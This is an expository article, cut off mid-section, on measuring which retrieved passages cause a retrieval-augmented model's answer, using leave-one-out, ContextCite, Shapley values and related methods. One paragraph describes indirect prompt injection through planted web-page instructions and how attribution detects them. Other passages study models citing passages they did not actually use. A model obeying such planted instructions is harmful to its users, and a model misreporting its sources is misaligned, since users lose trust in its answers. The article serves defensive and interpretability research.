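# Leave-one-out and gradient attribution in retrieval-augmented generation, and their limits with closed commercial models

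## Retrieved passages, generated answers and what it means for one to cause the other

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question, software adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. Chatbots that search the web before replying work this way, as do tools that answer from medical papers or a company's own files. Many of these systems print citations next to their sentences, but the text of an answer doesn't show which passage produced it, or whether any did.

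Context attribution is the task of finding out which retrieved passages caused a generated answer. One family of methods removes or alters parts of the retrieved text and measures the change in the answer. The simplest of these methods, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time. The other family uses gradients, which measure how strongly the answer's probability responds to a tiny change in the model's numerical representation of each input word. Both families assume that a passage can cause an answer, an idea that needs a careful definition.

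### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder turned each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. A second encoder did the same for the question. The retriever then picked the few chunks whose embeddings had the largest inner product with the question's embedding (the two lists multiplied entry by entry, then summed). A language model with 400 million parameters, small by today's standards, received the question joined to a chunk and wrote the answer.

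In that design, the model processed each chunk separately, and the system averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to chunks the retriever had scored highly. The calculation therefore showed roughly which chunk mattered for which word. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, the chunk that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* carried most of the weight at the start of that title, and no chunk stood out for the rest of it. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could finish the title from its own parameters. Most current systems don't show each chunk's influence in this way. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the retrieved documents go into the model's prompt together. The model processes them in one pass, and their influences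 mix.

Some newer systems search repeatedly while they work on a question, a pattern that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from one-shot retrieval. One search and one answer are enough to raise the problem of attribution, as an invented example shows. Someone asks in which year a certain bridge reopened, and the retriever returns three passages:

- Passage A: "The bridge reopened to traffic in 2019."
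- Passage B: "The county paid for the repairs."
- Passage C: "Trout live in the river upstream of the town."

The model answers "2019". The three passages together form the context. A source is any unit of the context that receives a score. Here each source is a passage, but it could also be a sentence or a token.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The model looks up an embedding for each token in the prompt (here, one list of numbers per token rather than per passage). It runs these lists through its layers and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then either picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the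 longer text. This repeats until the chosen token is one that marks the end.

Write $C$ for the context, $Q$ for the question and $R$ for a response made of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The probability of the whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set it out:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

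Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model splits "2019" into the tokens "20" and "19". It gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.80. The whole response has a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. This product becomes very small for longer responses. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. Researchers therefore prefer the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. For "2019" it is −0.05 − 0.22 = −0.27. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a fall of 0.69 means that the probability has halved, whatever it was before.

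Each factor in the product depends only on earlier text. Anyone with access to the probabilities can therefore compute how probable an existing response would have been under a different context, without generating anything new. This is called forced scoring, and much of attribution relies on it. The formula also works for part of a response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute one sentence of a long answer by multiplying only the factors for that sentence's tokens and holding the earlier part of the answer fixed.

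### Causing a statement and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gave separate names to two concepts that different research communities had both called "attribution". Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement. Formally, a function takes a statement and a source and returns 1 if the source corroborates the statement and 0 if not. Corroboration can mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase or logical entailment. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Its function returns a degree of importance between 0 and 1, based on the counterfactual of what the model would have done without the source.

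Worledge and colleagues focused on training data, so their counterfactual was a model trained without the document. In an appendix, they sketch the version that matters for retrieval, in which the source is removed from the prompt instead. Testing this version takes far less compute because it requires running the model again rather than retraining it.

Researchers must also choose what to compare. One option is the model's loss on the original response, which is the response's negative log-probability. The other is whether the new output still supports the original statement. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the answer without some source becomes "3,475,000 meters", the statement is still supported, so by this test the source did not contribute. If the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute. Comparing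 losses requires probabilities, but comparing outputs can work from text alone, which is important when a provider withholds the probabilities.

A corroborative attribution does not depend on the model, since passage A supports "2019" whichever system generated that answer. A contributive attribution holds for only one model, because another could have produced the same year without relying on passage A.

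For the bridge, A presumably both supports the answer and causes it. Suppose that A had also said that the bridge closed in 2016, and that the model misread the passage and answered "2016". Nothing in the context supports the claim that the bridge reopened in 2016, so a search for supporting passages finds none. Yet A caused the answer, because the model would almost certainly not have produced that number without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar case to argue for contributive attribution, because it identifies the misread passage, which a person correcting the error needs to find.

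A document can also support an answer without having caused it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have relied on in-weight knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without the context, and then cited a document that fits. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so comparing the answer with the document can't show which one occurred.

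In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact had answered from knowledge stored in its weights. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. An automatic entailment checker, which judges whether a passage implies a statement, identified these claims no better than chance for any of the six models. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees with it. This explanation is persuasive for ordinary passages but fits their experiment less well, because the edits had removed the original fact from every passage and a competent checker should have noticed the contradiction. The result probably reflects weak checkers as much as the limits of checking for support.

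Researchers disagree about what "contribute" should mean when the model already knows the fact. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, separate the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. If the model learned the bridge's year in training, removing passage A may barely change the answer, so A gets a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would accept this score, because they think a statement drawn from knowledge in the model's weights should not be attributed to any part of the context. Trinh and colleagues count it as a failure, since someone who sees the low score may discard a passage that would verify the answer. That concern is fair, but a score that credits A whenever A contains the right fact comes close to measuring corroboration, whereas a causal score must allow for the possibility that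 no passage caused the answer.

### Convincing attributions and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made it. In the bridge example, a highlight on "2019" in passage A looks right to anyone, even if the model learned the year in training and made no use of A. Conversely, a high score on the word "the" might be faithful even though it looks absurd.

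People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches a model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and need no explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions does not help either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because good-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

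The plausible attributions that most users see are the model's own citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and repeated the question. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt. The same thing happened with 52 of 371 claims on one set of questions, and with none when they left out the copied words. The experiment shows that citations can follow surface wording. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, because the edited cartoon passage did contain Ledger's name. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the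 original form of this test, concede that it assumes the inserted text does not change how the model reaches the answer.

Papers on attribution use the word "faithful" in different senses. For Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation must both support the statement and have a causal effect on it, so a citation of the misread passage A could never qualify. Jacovi and Goldberg's sense is broader and suits contributive attribution better, because it counts an attribution as faithful if it reflects what influenced the model, whether or not the influence was a good one. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will go wrong somewhere. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions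 and can lead to conclusions that vary between tasks and models.

### Who wants to know

Someone who has to act on an answer may need to check both whether sources support it and which sources caused it. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer with a machine-drafted rental contract, who needs to know whether it complies with local law (support) and whether it borrows from contracts written for another state (cause). Their example concerns training documents, but the distinction applies to retrieved ones too. The two kinds of attribution can also work together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their method, ContextCite, to find the sentences that had most influenced an answer, then gave the model only those sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than giving the model the whole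 context.

People who build these systems want to debug retrieval. If the model wrongly gives 2015 as the year the bridge reopened, the retriever may have fetched a bad passage or the model may have failed to use a good one, and the two faults need different repairs. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the risk of error rises by 30% to 70% when a model draws on the context where it should have used knowledge stored in its weights, or the reverse. It suggests that a system could search again when it detects that the model has not used the evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that answers improved when they cut the context to its most influential sentences and ran the model again.

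In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping that a retriever will fetch the page and the model will follow them. Users may not notice, because the answer can look normal and few of them read every retrieved page. The planted instruction should still get a high attribution score, because it caused the response. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests with two kinds of attack, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

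Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and compute its probabilities and gradients directly. Users can reach a closed model only through its provider's interface, which does not expose the parameters and, as Abbas and colleagues note of closed frontier models, may not expose the log-probabilities either.

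## Removing one passage and measuring the change

The leave-one-out score of a source is the fall in the log-probability of the original response when that source disappears from the context. For a source $s$,

$$\text{LOO}(s) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s, Q)$$

where $C \setminus s$ is the context without $s$. Both terms concern the same response $R$, the one the model wrote when it had the full context.

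In the bridge example, replace the earlier probability for "2019" with a rounder invented one, 0.90. Removing each passage in turn gives three more probabilities and a score for each passage:

| Passage removed | Probability of "2019" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| A (reopened in 2019) | 0.15 | ln(0.90 / 0.15) ≈ 1.79 |
| B (county paid) | 0.88 | ln(0.90 / 0.88) ≈ 0.02 |
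| C (trout) | 0.90 | ln(0.90 / 0.90) = 0 |

A score of 1.79 means the answer was six times as probable with passage A as without it. A drop in probability from 0.006 to 0.001 would produce the same score, although the model would hardly ever give the answer in either case.

Scores can also be negative. Suppose a fourth passage gave the year as 2018, and removing it raised the probability of "2019" from 0.90 to 0.97. Its score would be −0.07, because including it made the answer less likely. Researchers treat negative scores differently depending on their purpose. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) scores single words of a prompt and ignores the sign, because a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. It also divides each score by the number of tokens in the response, so that long and short responses can be compared. Trinh and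 colleagues set negative scores to zero because they want to know which passages supplied the answer.

### Rescoring an answer and generating a new one

Forced scoring computes the second term in the formula without generating any text. It takes one forward pass, meaning one run through the model's layers. Generating a new answer would take longer because the model needs a separate pass for each token.

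Generating a new answer also shows what the model would say instead. Without passage A, it might reply "2018", or that the passages don't mention the year. A forced score can't distinguish these outcomes, since it measures only how much less likely "2019" has become. But a new answer can miss small effects. Without passage B, "2019" is still by far the most probable reply, so the text would probably stay the same despite B's slight influence. The answer can also change by chance if the software picks tokens at random. When "2019" has a probability of 0.90, about one run in ten produces something else even with the context unchanged, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the removed passage mattered.

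Forced scoring has its own weakness because it measures the probability of an exact string. If removing passage B made the model prefer "In 2019" to "2019", B would get a high score even though the answer meant the same thing. The risk grows with the length of the response, because a long answer has many equivalent wordings and a source can affect the wording without affecting the content.

### Scoring one statement

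For a single statement, made of the response tokens $r_a, \dots, r_b$, the score sums the differences for those tokens alone:

$$\text{LOO}(s; a, b) = \sum_{k=a}^{b} \Big[ \log p(r_k \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}) - \log p(r_k \mid C \setminus s, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}) \Big]$$

If the model had answered "The bridge reopened in 2019. The county paid for the repairs," passage A would score highly for the first sentence and passage B for the second. Scoring the second sentence takes almost no extra computation, because each forward pass already gives a probability for every token in the response. The log-probabilities of the tokens add, so the sentence scores sum exactly to the score of the whole response.

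*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses sentence scores to look for claims that the context doesn't support. It rescores the fixed answer with each chunk of the context removed, averages the drop in score over the tokens of each sentence, and records the largest drop any chunk causes. Since a claim can rest on several passages, it also records the mean drop and the average of the top two.

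### Removals that change the remaining text

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Here "He" refers to Charlie, but if the middle sentence is removed, it refers to John.

Suppose someone asks whether John visits San Francisco, and the model replies that the text doesn't mention it. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes the remaining text imply that John does visit. The original reply becomes improbable, so the sentence about Charlie gets a high score for an answer about John. The score is correct as a measurement, because the reply does depend on that sentence. But the sentence mattered because it gave the pronoun something to refer to, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had used the fact that Charlie lives in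 New York.

Removing a whole passage causes less trouble than removing a sentence, because a pronoun and its noun usually fall in the same passage. But a system that cuts text into 100-word chunks, as Lewis and colleagues' did, will sometimes put the noun in one chunk and the pronoun in the next. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that software could put a placeholder where the missing text was, but a placeholder wouldn't identify who "he" is. Someone could instead rewrite every sentence to stand alone before computing any scores, but the scores would then describe a different context from the one the model used to write the answer.

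### Statements that follow from earlier statements

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' other hard case is a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context gives the year of birth, and the model calculates the age. Forced scoring keeps the first sentence of the response in place after the source is removed, so the model can still calculate the age from that sentence. With invented numbers, removing the source might lower the probability of "1990" from 0.95 to 0.02, a score of 3.86, but lower the probability of "34" only from 0.97 to 0.96, a score of 0.01. Someone checking only the age would find no source for it, although it depends entirely on the context.

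The score for a single statement measures only the source's direct effect, with the model's earlier text held constant. Here the source affects the statement almost entirely through the earlier sentence. Scoring the entire response would credit the source with 3.87, but would no longer show which statement the credit belongs to. Missing indirect effects is a bigger problem for models that write long reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "2019", the final answer can follow from it even if passage A is removed.

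One remedy is to trace influence through the generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated token to the prompt tokens and earlier generated tokens that influenced it, then adds up the influence that reaches a chosen token along all paths. This would attribute "34" to the year in the source by way of "1990". *Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations, where an assistant's reply may summarise a document from many turns earlier. It attributes a span of text to earlier turns, then repeats this for those turns until it reaches the original sources. On a benchmark of 3,970 spans from 685 conversations, a single pass found 11% to 38% of the true sources, and repeated tracing found 82% to 94%. These figures measure recall, so they do not count any irrelevant turns that the tracing also picked up.

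A passage can also score low because another passage repeats the fact or because the model remembers it, as Abbas and colleagues note. They tested whether leave-one-out scores could distinguish between claims a model took from its passages and claims it made from memory. Their measure was the chance that a claim of one kind outscores a claim of the other, where guessing would give 0.5. Across six models, the result for leave-one-out was 0.54 to 0.67. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75.

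Leave-one-out seems to work better for finding a decisive sentence when one exists. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) used it to find the sentences that caused AI agents' actions. The top-ranked sentences included a responsible one in 81.25% of cases at the strictest cut-off, 93.75% at the next and 100% at the loosest. These percentages are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests a small test set.

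### The cost of exact scores

A context with $n$ sources needs $n + 1$ forward passes, one with every source present and one for each removal. The bridge example takes four. Software can skip the full-context pass if it recorded the probabilities while the model generated the answer. Longer contexts take much more computation, because doubling the number of sources doubles both the number of passes and the amount of text the model processes in each one. If every source has $T$ tokens and the model has $P$ parameters, the removals take about $2PTn(n-1)$ arithmetic operations.

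In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tried to approximate these scores with less computation. They mainly used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and repeated some experiments with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They tested about 1,000 questions from each of three sets, covering Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from more than one article, the average context has 41 sentences. Scoring every sentence exactly takes about 40 times as much computation as reading the context once.

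Liu and colleagues first reduce computation by caching, which reuses results the model has already computed. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and uses them to process later tokens. They depend only on the token itself and the text before it. If software removes passage C from the bridge prompt, the keys and values for A and B are still correct, so the model can reuse them. Removing A means the model must recompute those for B and C. In theory, caching halves the computation, averaged over all the removals. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, and the scores changed only by rounding errors.

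A second way to reduce computation is to search the context in two stages. Software first removes each paragraph in turn and keeps the few with the highest scores. It then removes each sentence in turn from this shortened context. For a context of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, exact scoring needs 50 passes over 49 sentences, or 2,450 sentence readings. The two-stage search makes ten passes over 45 sentences and, if it keeps two paragraphs, ten more over nine sentences. The total is 540 sentence readings, about 4.5 times fewer.

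The two-stage search works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails when two paragraphs contain the same fact, because removing either one changes little, so the search may discard both. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicates before computing any scores.

The largest reduction in computation comes from using a smaller proxy model to score an answer written by the larger one. The proxy doesn't need to be able to write the answer itself, because forced scoring only measures how the answer's probability changes. Scores from a proxy with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and a proxy with one billion parameters still reached 0.88. Both proxies came from the same family as the large model. Proxies from other families agreed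 with it somewhat less well, so they may be less reliable as substitutes for a closed model. Alternatively, the proxy can screen the sources so that the large model rescores only the best of them. The 8-billion-parameter proxy's top ten sources included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's own scores.

Combining the methods made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues report that the 300-fold speed-up came with a 10% drop in mean average precision, which measures how near the top a ranking places the right sources. In this measurement, the right sources were sentences that people had marked as important. AttriBoT matched these human labels more closely than it matched the large model's own exact scores. Contributive attribution is about the model's own scores, so the 10% figure understates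 the loss.

These approximations come with no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, devised a method that has one, under an assumption about the model. They give each token $i$ a dial $w_i$ that runs from 0, fully present, to 1, removed. The log-probability of the response becomes a function $\phi$ of all the dials, and turning only dial $i$ all the way up gives a Taylor series:

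$$\phi(\text{token } i \text{ removed}) = \phi(\text{full context}) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots$$

with every derivative taken at the full context. The algorithm computes the first derivatives for all tokens at once and estimates the later terms from random combinations of dials. For the few tokens whose estimates are least certain, it simply carries out the removal.

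Liaw and colleagues assume that the later terms shrink quickly, a property called stability. If this holds, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the prompt. Ignoring the constant factor, an error of 0.01 requires about 215 evaluations. They also proved that no algorithm limited to the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor.

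Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass because it includes derivatives, which also require access to the model's parameters. Whether stability holds depends partly on how the method reduces a token's influence, and researchers have not settled on one design. Liaw and colleagues gradually weaken the model's attention to a token. They saw the expected shrinkage in a Llama model with a billion parameters, which is encouraging but doesn't settle whether the same happens in models many times larger.

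### Comparing whole distributions

Leave-one-out considers only the tokens that the model wrote. At each position the model also gives a probability to every other token in its vocabulary, and removing a source can shift those as well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the complete distributions. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and keeps the original response fixed, just as leave-one-out does. At each position in the response it takes the next-token distribution with the sentence, $P$, and without it, $P'$, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

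$$\text{JSD}(P, P') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P'(v)\log\frac{P'(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \frac{P + P'}{2}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. A sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over all the tokens of the response.

In the bridge example, if "2019" is a single token and all other tokens are grouped together, removing passage A changes the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.85, a divergence of about 0.32. Removing B gives about 0.0005. This ranking matches the leave-one-out ranking, but the two measures can disagree. If removing the trout passage moved some probability from "2018" to "2020" and left "2019" at 0.90, its leave-one-out score would stay at 0 but its divergence would be above 0. The divergence also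 has no sign, so a passage that supported 2018 would look like a contributor to "2019". But the divergence has an upper limit, which helps in long responses, where a single token whose probability falls to nearly zero can dominate a leave-one-out score.

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three sets of questions, with contexts averaging 5, 51 and 94 sentences. They used Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and counted how often the top-scoring sentence was one the dataset's makers had labelled as containing the answer. ARC-JSD beat all four baselines, improving accuracy by about 10.7% on average. Two of the baselines were versions of ContextCite, which removes random groups of sentences, and another was a gradient method by Qi and colleagues. ARC-JSD also performed best on two further models, the larger with 80 billion parameters. In the response "A mosquito has two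 wings", the token "two" contributed most to the score.

ARC-JSD's reported speed-up of up to three times is relative to ContextCite with 256 passes. ARC-JSD needs as many passes as leave-one-out, so for contexts of more than 32 sentences it takes more compute than ContextCite with 32 passes, which was less accurate in these tests.

It is less clear that the accuracy comes from the divergence itself, because the four baselines did not include plain leave-one-out. Li and colleagues report that removing the sentence with the highest divergence causes the largest drop in the answer's likelihood. If that is generally true, leave-one-out would pick the same sentence, and the gain would come from removing sentences one at a time. The labels also limit the result, because they mark sentences that support the correct answer, whether or not the model relied on them.

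Some of the printed scores don't fit the formula either. For the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", the top sentence scores 41.86. Even in bits, where the limit is 1 per token, that score would require an answer of at least 42 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as having little supporting evidence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, but that threshold is hard to apply while the scale of the scores is uncertain.

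## Removing passages in combination: surrogate models and Shapley values

Suppose the retriever returns three passages about the bridge, each saying that it reopened in 2019. Assume that the model answers "2019" if and only if the context contains at least one of them. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the model gives this answer from the set of passages $S$, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one passage leaves two that state the year, so every passage gets a leave-one-out score of 0, even though removing all three would change the answer.

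Detecting the influence of duplicated text requires removing several sources at once. Three passages have eight subsets, including the empty one. There is more than one reasonable way to turn the eight results into a score for each passage.

### Dividing the credit

One way is to add the passages to an empty context in a random order and credit each with the change it makes. Whichever passage comes first takes $v$ from 0 to 1, and the other two change nothing. Each passage comes first in two of the six possible orders, so its average credit is 1/3. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For $n$ sources it is

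$$\phi(s) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus s} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup s) - v(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $s$.

Another way is to fit a linear model to all eight results by least squares. Each passage gets a variable $x$ that is 1 when the passage is present and 0 when it is absent, and the linear model is $v \approx b + w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_C x_C$. The coefficient $w_A$ is then the average result with A minus the average result without it. The language model outputs "2019" for all four subsets that contain A and for three of the four that don't, so $w_A$ = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

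These scores measure different things. The leave-one-out score is the right one for deciding whether to delete a single passage, and it is correctly 0 here because the deletion would change nothing. Shapley values are suited to dividing the whole effect of the context among the passages, since they always add up to the difference between the full context and the empty one. The slope is a passage's average effect when each of the others has an even chance of being present.

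Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that exact duplicates should each score zero, because neither adds information that the other lacks. They worry that sharing credit among copies creates a false impression of several independent sources, and that an attacker could make an instruction look important by repeating it. But under their rule, if an attacker plants the same instruction twice, both copies score zero, which hides the attack. The rule also fits poorly with their own example of two people giving the same directions to a café. They want to credit the first speaker, but their formula credits neither.

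In the opposite case, an answer needs two passages together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Alice or Charlie is taller, when one passage says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie. Removing either passage destroys the answer, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the total effect. The Shapley value credits whichever passage is added second, and averaging over both orders gives each passage 1/2. The surrogate model's slope for each passage is also 1/2, because the language model answers from half the subsets that contain the passage and from none that lack it.

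Wang and colleagues also consider giving the model one passage at a time and measuring how probable the answer is from that passage alone. The table compares the score that each method gives to every relevant passage:

| Case | Leave-one-out | Passage alone | Shapley value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages, any one suffices | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Two passages, either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
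| Two passages, both needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value and the slope find the relevant passages in every row, but they give two duplicate passages the same scores as two passages that depend on each other. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases, so it is still worth computing too.

### Fitting a line to random ablations

Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, and an average HotpotQA context, at about 42 sentences, has about 4.4 trillion. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

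ContextCite instead fits a line to a small random sample of subsets. The line is a surrogate model, meaning a simple formula that predicts how probable the original response would be under a given ablation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Keep or remove each of the $d$ sources with equal probability, and record the choices as a list of ones and zeros, $x$.
2. Use forced scoring to find $p$, the probability of the original response given the sources that remain.
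3. Convert $p$ to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. After $m$ such ablations, choose the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\text{logit}(p_j) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The surrogate fits the logit because a linear function can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Using the logit also puts the scores on a different scale from leave-one-out. Removing passage A lowered the probability of "2019" from 0.90 to 0.15, which is a drop of 1.79 in log-probability but 3.93 in logit.

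The last term of the formula penalises large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. This form of regression, called LASSO, sets a source's weight to exactly zero unless the source improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and they used 32 ablations. Ordinary least squares would have 99 unknowns and only 32 equations, so infinitely many solutions would fit perfectly. LASSO could still find a good one because two sentences were responsible for most of the response. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

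If $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$. Doubling the context from 98 sentences to 196 therefore raises the number by only about 15%, while doubling the number of sentences that matter doubles it. Each ablation removes half the context on average, so 32 ablations process about as much text as 16 readings of the full context, compared with 97 for leave-one-out. The same 32 passes can be used for every statement in the response, since only the regression has to be repeated.

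The method therefore depends on only a few sources being relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sentences whose individual removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and usually found only a handful. That check misses duplicated sentences, because removing one copy changes little. *Tokengeist* applied ContextCite with 64 ablations to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and notes that the fit is underdetermined and returns only a few non-zero weights. If a response drew on many sentences, the method would miss some of them.

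### Where a straight line fails

The line fitted to the three duplicate passages has a constant of 1/2 and a slope of 1/4 for each passage. It predicts 0.5 for the empty context and 1.25 for the full one, but the true results are 0 and 1. Even so, the slopes correctly mark all three passages as relevant.

With more copies, the slopes become too small to detect. A copy matters only when all the others are absent, so with $n$ copies the slope is $1/2^{n-1}$. For ten copies it is 1/512, whereas the Shapley value is 1/10. A set of 32 random ablations has about a 3% chance of including one that removes all ten copies. Without such an ablation, ContextCite would give the copies scores of about zero, as leave-one-out does.

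Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking the surrogate's predictions against them. With ten copies, however, nearly all of those ablations would also contain at least one copy, so the surrogate would pass the check. One more pass, with the whole context removed, would reveal the problem. Liaw and colleagues object more broadly that surrogate models have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern language models and can be inaccurate when parts of the context interact.

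Kernel SHAP, an older method, fits the same kind of line but weights the ablations so that the slopes become Shapley values. A subset $S$ of $d$ sources gets the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and full contexts, so the line has to match both results exactly. For the three duplicates, the constant is therefore 0 and the slopes sum to 1, so by symmetry each slope is 1/3. With ten sources, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this weighting with ContextCite's equal weighting, equal weighting found sources whose removal had a larger effect, especially with few ablations.

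### Two tests and a benchmark

Researchers need a way to judge scores for responses whose true causes nobody knows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

$$\text{Drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top-}k,\, Q)$$

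A larger drop means that the method found more influential sources. At $k = 1$, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, which by definition finds the single most damaging removal. Other methods can beat it at higher $k$, because removing two sources together may cause a large drop even if each scores zero on its own.

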